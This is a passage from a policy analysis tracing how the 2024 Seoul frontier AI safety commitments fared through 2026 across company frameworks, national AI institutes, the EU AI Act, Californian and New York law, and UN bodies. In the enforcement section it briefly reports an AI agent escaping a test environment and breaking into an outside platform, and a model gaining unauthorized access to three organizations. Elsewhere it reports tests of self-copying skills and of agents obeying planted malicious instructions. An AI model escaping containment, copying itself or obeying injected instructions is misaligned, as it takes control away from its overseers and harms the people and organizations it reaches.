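The models' growing ability explains the timing of these changes better than the summits, since a promise to stop restricts a company only when its models near a threshold. Before OpenAI rewrote its rules in April 2025, it had judged that one of its products, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. xAI dropped its draft thresholds a month after releasing a model that had crossed some of them. In the first half of 2026, companies had models they considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions.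 These dates are spread across a year, and each matches what the company's own models could do. A single shock in February 2025 should have produced changes closer together, though a slow loss of outside pressure could also have produced changes this far apart.

American politics could also explain the pattern, since all five companies are American or American-owned and Vance had said in Paris that the United States would put opportunity first. But METR's December 2025 index marks the frameworks of only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as updated, out of twelve companies. Apart from Meta, which replaced its framework the following April, the other eight are not among the leaders in capability. Amazon, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia are also American, and all twelve companies went through the same change of theme at the summits. Being near the frontier therefore predicts a revision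 better than nationality or exposure to the summits does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and there is no record of how often the smaller companies approach their own thresholds.

Three comparisons could in principle separate the causes further. The first is between clauses with and without a deadline. Clause IV had no deadline and weakened most, so the end of the deadline cannot be the whole explanation. That would have stopped publication but left the undated clauses unaffected. The undated clauses also did not all weaken together, as they might have if companies had simply stopped caring. In December 2025, eleven of twelve frameworks still covered the security of model weights, a promise that also serves the company. The clauses that weakened were those that could stop a product or let outsiders check on the company.

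Comparing signatories with non-signatories is almost useless for judging whether the promise itself mattered. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and published nothing, but the three Chinese companies that signed published nothing either. All the leading American developers signed, so there is no American non-signatory with a similar model to serve as a control.

The third comparison is between promises that became part of the law and those that stayed voluntary. California and the EU have since made published frameworks part of their rules for the largest developers. If outside pressure makes companies keep promises, the promises now covered by law should hold while the others weaken. The evidence so far roughly fits. As the legal deadlines approached, the leading companies published fuller frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026)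 described its legal document as explaining how its practices align with the new requirements, while its older framework remained the basis for internal practices that go further. The pause promises, which are in the voluntary documents, did weaken.

California's law may also have led companies to promise less. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to commit to less in it. Anthropic and Meta both retreated from their commitments after the law passed. Neither is known to have cited it as a reason, but fear of fines would produce the same pattern as declining interest in safety at the summits.

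The change of theme could still have mattered because the Paris statement left out the shared thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. A company that fears being undercut by a competitor needs such thresholds, and the companies that cited competition were describing the lack of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the Future of Life Institute's findings that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. It is impossible to know whether governments would have agreed on thresholds at a summit still devoted to safety. Ministers had given themselves less than nine months to do so and had not settled who would check compliance.

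## What became of the government bodies created for AI safety

The thresholds that companies loosened in 2025 and 2026 were ones they had set themselves, because governments never produced the shared thresholds they had planned. Governments had more success keeping promises that they assigned to paid staff. The first two summits led to AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, a network linking such institutes, and the International AI Safety Report. All four were still active in 2026, although the two institutes and the network had dropped "safety" from their names.

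As Peters and Hogwood warned, an office's name is a poor guide to its work. Task lists, money and published tests are better evidence.

### The British institute

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

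The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

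Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute dropping bias from its work, but on severe risks its later publications mostly support what both men said. In a written statement to Parliament ten days after Munich (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. A national security body with a strictly criminal and military remit would have had no reason to study risks from the models themselves.

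The institute continued to study the risk of models copying themselves without permission, which ministers at Seoul had named as one of the severe risks. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

In November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people can oversee it. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

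Other work fits the new name more closely. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute's large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, published in *Science* in December 2025, fits the old remit better. In April 2025 OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, but the institute continued to study it.

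The AI Security Institute also has more resources than the other bodies. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

But funding doesn't give the institute access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on the same kind of voluntary cooperation that companies and governments discussed at Bletchley.

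That cooperation broke down briefly in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported an American official's explanation that the aim was to secure American systems first and that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Seventeen days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work.

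### The American institute

The United States put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of what Britain was spending. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's task as defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024, it and the British institute published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development.

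On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", yet most of the new tasks concern national security. CAISI is to:

- develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
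- make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the abilities of American and rival countries' AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter;
- work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on evaluation;
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

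The second task continues the old institute's work almost unchanged. The third shifts suspicion to adversaries' systems, the only ones in which the American list mentions covert behaviour. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries had worried that any frontier model might deceive people or escape oversight. The American list doesn't mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to add, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control in advance the way they can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code.

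CAISI's published tests changed in the same way. The institute's most prominent test in 2024 was of an American model before its release, but in 2025 it was of Chinese models already on the market. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. It later published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

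CAISI has continued to test American models. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and a year later the White House insisted on testing American models before the British could. But the public sees less of the results than it did for the 2024 tests.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the American institute's "core mission". He was right about its work on weapons and hacking. The institute has survived, but its mandate has weakened because its original, wider job of defining what could go wrong with AI has shrunk.

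### The network and the expert report

The leaders at Seoul wanted a network of institutes to speed up the science of AI safety. In their statement of intent, reprinted by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they suggested that members might share information about models, build tests together and monitor harms and safety incidents. The network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

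In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government explained that priorities had evolved and emphasized public trust as a condition for people adopting AI. NIST was blunter about American purposes, writing in its account of the network about reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

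All ten members stayed, including the United States, whose government rejects global governance of AI. The new name may have helped, because an American official can defend a meeting about measurement more easily than one about safety. Hansen imagined officials who call a disease a technical matter so that public debate doesn't endanger the funding to fight it. Nobody has said that this was the reason for the new name, but the name would have the same effect.

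In early 2026, the network listed eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, publish their methods so that others can repeat the tests, and check performance in several languages. The network left open whether evaluations should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how what is being measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants noted that tests don't always measure risk. That is true of general benchmarks, but a network founded on the science of AI safety would once have treated the link to harm as the reason for testing.

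The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and get a model to show its full ability. Three members also published papers on open questions in AI measurement. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, except for material such as weapons-related test data and methods of defeating safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision that a test is meant to inform. Next, the network plans to work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Neither of the network's two 2026 accounts of its work mentions the incident monitoring that leaders suggested at Seoul.

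The International AI Safety Report changed least. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Ministers at Seoul had resolved to support future reports, and a second edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Its title still included "safety", although the host government was keeping the word out of the summit declaration.

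The second edition narrowed its subject to risks emerging at the frontier of what AI can do. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment lost the separate sections they had in 2025. Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks stayed, along with effects on jobs and human autonomy. The last two are hardly national security matters, so the experts chose risks more for being new than for being security threats. The United States backed the first edition but reportedly not the second. The report can be published without every government's consent, which is probably one reason it survived.

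| | Task at the start | Task in 2026 | Resources | Published testing | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | All risks, from bias to loss of control | Severe risks with security implications, and still loss of control | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff; £120 million more promised | Trends report and persuasion study, 2025; comparison of models' hacking abilities, 2026 | Bias and freedom of speech |
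| American institute | Defining AI risks and advising on them | Security standards, weapons and hacking tests, assessment of foreign AI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Two American models in 2024; Chinese models after the renaming | Wider risk guidance; loss of control is not on the task list |
| International network | The science of AI safety | The science of measuring advanced AI | Staff of ten members, with Britain coordinating | Testing guidance, 2026 | Incident monitoring |
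| International AI Safety Report | Summarizing evidence on the risks of advanced AI | The same, for emerging risks | Over 100 outside experts | None of its own; it reviews other people's | Separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |

### The thresholds that no body had to write

The ministers at Seoul promised to address severe risk by sharing testing methods through their institutes and working together on guidelines for safety testing. In the same statement, they said they hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

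The testing promise led to the guidance of July 2026, which came 26 months later and contained less about safety than the ministers had intended. Governments never jointly agreed on the promised risk thresholds. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did some preparatory work by holding a public consultation on them in the summer of 2024, but thresholds appear in neither later summit's text nor the network's eight points of agreement.

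The most obvious difference between the two promises is that only one had staff. The ministers named partners for the work on thresholds, including companies and researchers, but did not require any office to produce a draft. When the deadline passed without a document, no official was responsible for the failure and no government had to explain it.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because thresholds are also harder to agree on. Two countries can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on anything else, but to set a threshold they have to decide how much danger they will accept and what a company must do when a model exceeds it. The institutes can advise their governments on these questions but have no authority to settle them. An American election also fell before the deadline, and the science was immature. If evaluators haven't agreed whether to use risk models, they have no common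 way to judge danger from a test score.

Companies were left to set their own, although in May 2024 the UK government had expected the leading developers to consult governments and safety institutes.

In November 2026 the British government gave its institute the related job of publishing details of new international standards for governments to discuss at the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This time a body with a budget has to write the first draft, but it is not clear whether the standards will include thresholds.

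### From safety to national security

The renaming of the two institutes was only partly desecuritization. The governments at Bletchley named no enemy, but at Munich Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". In Corry's terms, this is a move from risk toward threat. The American task list goes further, identifying the attackers as foreign adversaries.

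Hansen calls this replacement. Staff and laboratories that had worked on accidents, bias and unfairness turned to threats from criminals, terrorists and rival states. The American case fits this pattern closely, and the American body even used its existing testing methods on a rival's products. The British case fits less well, because the institute kept working on models that might escape control, a danger that involves no enemy. The network moved from safety to technical cooperation instead, and is the closest of the four to desecuritization in the ordinary sense.

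The change of summit theme can't explain all of this. Britain's government was at odds with the new theme, having refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it covered too little about national security. It announced its institute's new name within days of the summit. In the United States, a new president had taken office and would probably have reshaped the institute whatever the summit's theme.

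There is a good case for the narrower remit. An institute with a hundred or so technical staff can't study everything, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that overstretching those staff would damage its most important asset. Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, but no other public body could test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. A security mission also attracts support across parties. MacKenzie credits bipartisan support for the survival of the American institute under a president who had scrapped his predecessor's AI order. The British institute's promised funding increase came in a package that also paid for a biosecurity laboratory and cyber defences.

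Critics object to what the institutes gave up. A regulator can act on a complaint that an AI system discriminates, but it seldom has early access to the model or the staff to test it. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from an American research institute critical of the large technology companies, raises the concern that the partnership with the defence laboratory signals a turn toward using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now argues that such systems themselves threaten national security because of their cyber vulnerabilities. An institute close to the military might find it awkward to raise that threat.

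The narrow frame can also undermine the testing it is supposed to protect. Once governments treat a model as a strategic asset, they have a reason to keep it from other governments, including friendly ones. The White House request of September 2026 rested on this reasoning. Safety testing by allies had continued after the turn to opportunity in Paris and after the institutes dropped "safety" from their names, but an appeal to national security interrupted it.

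## Where the commitments moved: reporting schemes, laws and the United Nations

The AI safety institutes can advise companies but cannot oblige them to do anything. Between 2023 and 2026, other bodies wrote texts that cover much of what is in the Seoul commitments. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme, and a Chinese industry alliance has its own pledge. The EU, California and New York have passed laws. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum for all its members.

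### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and by that December their ministers had adopted a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 promised to monitor how companies applied the code, and the OECD wrote a questionnaire for companies to report on it. The final version came out in February 2025 for the Paris summit, which had no session on the companies' safety frameworks, although the questionnaire covers much the same subjects.

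The form has 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as risk assessment, security, governance and research spending. A company explains what it does, but doesn't have to set a threshold or promise to stop if it reaches one. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not verify them.

Nineteen organizations had reported by May 2025 and 25 by the end of that year. Another 35 reports followed by late November 2026. After the first batch, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, wrote in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that many of the AI companies reporting were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes four of them: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Cohere reported later, bringing the total to at least six of the twenty companies that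 signed at or after Seoul.

The reports are hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages, and that 13 of the first 24 organizations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third answered some questions by referring to their answers to other questions. Companies found the exercise useful internally because it made departments share information. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports, participants objected.

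In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, which it said would extend the scheme "beyond large model developers" (OECD, 2026). Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, which had filed none in 2025 and now held the G7 presidency, including one from RATP, the Paris transport operator. A South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. Mistral, the French signatory without a safety framework, pledged in May to file a report but had not done so by late November.

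The scheme still features at the summits, with an event in New Delhi in February 2026, but the Seoul commitments no longer do. It is growing, but mostly among organizations that will never train a frontier model. Participation is limited to organizations based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's AI principles, so Chinese companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax cannot take part.

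### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

Because these duties are brief, the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code explaining how to fulfil them. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the groups that produced the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show compliance with the act by following the code. A company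 that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The chapter covers almost everything the companies promised at Seoul. Signatories write a safety framework, define levels of risk in advance, name the people responsible and bring in outside evaluators. They may keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code adds deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for other serious harm.

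The code calls for less publication than the Seoul commitments did, so the strongest transparency clause became mainly a duty to inform officials. Companies send their framework and model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the code, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nine of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the nine had already published the safety framework they promised in Seoul, so among the Seoul companies, the code mostly attracted those that had kept that promise. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

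Mistral signed the EU code, yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies on safety in July 2026. These facts are compatible because the institute grades mainly on public evidence, while the code lets a company give its safety framework to the regulator, the AI Office, without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral has given the office a good framework, a poor one or none.

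### The first use of EU enforcement powers

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now examine models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. The office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

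The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model in use. Seoul clauses III and VIII cover the first two topics, but the summits had never asked about either. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine.

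OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions in October. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

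By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. It said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has not fined anyone under these rules.

The case may depend on the stage of development at which the AI Act begins to apply. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes at that stage. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Seoul text covers development as well as release, so the promises may have lost some of their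 scope when they gained legal force in the EU.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. These requirements closely resemble the Seoul clauses.

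A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives legal force to the Seoul condition that companies explain such changes. The act also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

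The duty to follow one's own framework had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high hacking risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that combined this hacking skill with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The threat of fines may therefore affect how companies interpret their frameworks as well as how much they promise in them.

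New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The agreed changes removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made the rest similar to California's law. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

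### China's industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, which works with a research institute under the industry ministry. One of them, Zhipu, had also signed the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models, set up safety teams, protect data and be more open about risks. They did not promise to define thresholds or halt development.

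*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes the Chinese text as focusing on "compliance, transparency, and controllability". Nobody outside the alliance has a formal role in checking it, but Chinese law requires some of what the pledge leaves open. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index credits Chinese companies with practices that follow from binding rules on reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. Zhipu's duty to report incidents is therefore more binding than anything it signed at Seoul, but no Chinese law requires it to publish the safety framework it promised.

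### Each clause and its later home

The table lists the strongest later text for each Seoul promise. In the EU rows, the code is optional, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory.

| Seoul promise | Later text | Legal force | Companies covered | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
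| The same, in New York | RAISE Act | Law | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| I. Assess risks | AI Act and EU code | Law | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| II. Set thresholds | SB 53 | Law, but each company chooses its own | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
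| III. Describe safeguards and secure weights | AI Act and EU code | Law | Providers of models with systemic risk in the EU | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| IV. Don't develop or deploy above the threshold | EU code | Optional | Code signatories, including nine from Seoul | August 2025 | None for the code itself; AI Act fines if a company fails to reduce risks |
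| V. Keep investing | OECD questionnaire | Voluntary | Any organization in an eligible country | February 2025 | None |
| VI. Assign people and resources | EU code | Optional | Code signatories, including nine from Seoul | August 2025 | None for the code itself |
| VII. Be transparent | SB 53 toward the public; AI Act toward officials | Law | Large frontier developers; providers of models with systemic risk in the EU | January 2026; August 2025 | $1 million per violation; 3% of turnover or €15 million |
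| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Parts of I, III and VII, in China | AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | 17 companies at first, including Zhipu | December 2024 | None |

Incident reporting has no row because the companies that made the Seoul commitments never promised it in a numbered clause. They agreed only to work toward sharing information. The governments' suggestion of joint monitoring faded from discussion, and legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany took up incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an industry version, an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability.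 They keep this information among themselves.

### The line that no law drew

All these texts call for companies to have a plan, and the laws allow penalties for those that don't. None of the texts contains the shared threshold for severe risks that ministers planned at Seoul. The EU code comes closest, because under it a company should proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the company itself defines the risk levels and makes that judgment.

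American legislators tried twice to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition the next year, then dropped it in negotiations with Hochul. Both bills would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the company's own document permitted the release, though neither set a numerical threshold.

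The EU could still set a threshold case by case. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and a few such orders would show other companies what it will not accept. This would be slow, and the Commission would be setting the threshold after a model had already caused alarm. Much would also depend on evidence that companies supply. In an open letter to EU leaders summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked for staff and tools to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

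Without a shared limit, the laws do not relieve the pressure from competitors that Anthropic blamed when it weakened its promise to pause. SB 53 requires a company to explain weakening a commitment like this but does not forbid it.

### Whether the promises moved at all

A later text that resembles an earlier promise may have other origins. Dates rule out some links, and a text that names Seoul as its source would be good evidence of a link.

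The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) traces the OECD reporting scheme to the Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. Some companies now use it to report on things they also promised at Seoul, but the G7 would have asked them to report even without that summit.

The AI Act is older than the Seoul commitments too. EU negotiators agreed its main content in December 2023, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. Work on the code, however, began about five months after Seoul, going by a copy of its chairs' statement on a Future of Life Institute website, which says the Commission appointed them nine months before publication. The AI Act required them to take international approaches into account. Velasco and colleagues say the code built on the summit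 commitments, and interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a European think tank, lists both the Seoul text and the Hiroshima code among its references. These are observers' statements, though, and a note from the drafters would be stronger evidence.

SB 53 came from a different line of bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the Seoul summit, and followed it with the narrower SB 53 after the veto. The findings in SB 53 do not cite the Seoul commitments. They note that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that voluntary reporting was not consistent enough. Most of those frameworks had appeared shortly before the Seoul deadline, so the law adopted a practice that Seoul had helped to spread, but not the commitments themselves.

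| Later text | First official step | Link to Seoul | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting | G7 request, March 2024 | None; it came first | A parallel scheme |
| EU code, safety chapter | Drafting from autumn 2024, under an act that came first | Velasco and colleagues say it built on the commitments | Probably moved, for nine signatories |
| SB 53 | Predecessor bill, February 2024 | Refers to voluntary frameworks, not to Seoul | The practice moved |
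| RAISE Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | Through California's law, which it now resembles | The practice moved, from 2027 |
| Chinese commitments | December 2024 | Similar subjects; *Advancing a Global Framework* lists both texts without connecting them | Uncertain |

All of these efforts except the RAISE Act began before the Paris summit, so the summit cannot have started them. A second draft of the EU code, for example, was already circulating in January 2025. The summits could have stopped them, however, because governments that had shifted their focus to opportunity might have dropped the frontier rules along with the word "safety". In New York, the new mood may have helped to remove the prohibition.

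In the EU, the evidence points the other way. According to the newsletter, some users of high-risk AI must begin assessing its effects on fundamental rights on 2 December 2027. The original act had set August 2026. The EU postponed those duties to spare businesses, but let its powers over the most capable models, the part of the law closest to Bletchley, begin on schedule.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

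The UN's work on AI also began before the summits changed direction. Its Secretary-General appointed an advisory body in October 2023, just before Bletchley. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. World leaders endorsed both that September, and the General Assembly set out their terms in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its task is to summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, excluding military uses, without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss such findings, first met in Geneva in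 July 2026. The next AI summit is due to take place there on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

The panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which started earlier and covers a narrower subject. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can ask a company for its safety framework, and their terms contain no equivalent of clause IV. The Seoul commitments have therefore not moved to the UN. The panel does share the report's job of informing governments, and the UN now gives governments a permanent forum in which to keep talking, as they promised in general terms at Bletchley.

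Wider membership gives a say to countries that other initiatives leave out. The advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Those countries will be affected by AI systems that a few companies build elsewhere, but they have had no say in how those systems are tested. China is excluded from the G7 scheme and did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, but it has a seat at the UN. A forum that includes everyone is also harder for a single host to redirect, because its terms are set by a resolution rather than by that year's organizers.

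*Advancing a Global Framework*, a report from China's World Internet Conference, makes the fullest case for putting the UN at the centre. It compares the task with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose repeated assessments helped governments agree on the facts. Its co-leads were the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the Paris summit who had asked for a separate process on the most advanced systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh now also chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI Act. His support for both a broad forum and a narrow regulator suggests that the two need not compete.

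Such a body is limited in what it can ask for. The same report acknowledges that differences in countries' development and priorities make consensus difficult. Countries that mainly want access to AI, countries that want to sell it and countries that fear it have to share one agenda, as they did in Paris. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the rivalry between the US and China as the main lesson of the year's meetings.

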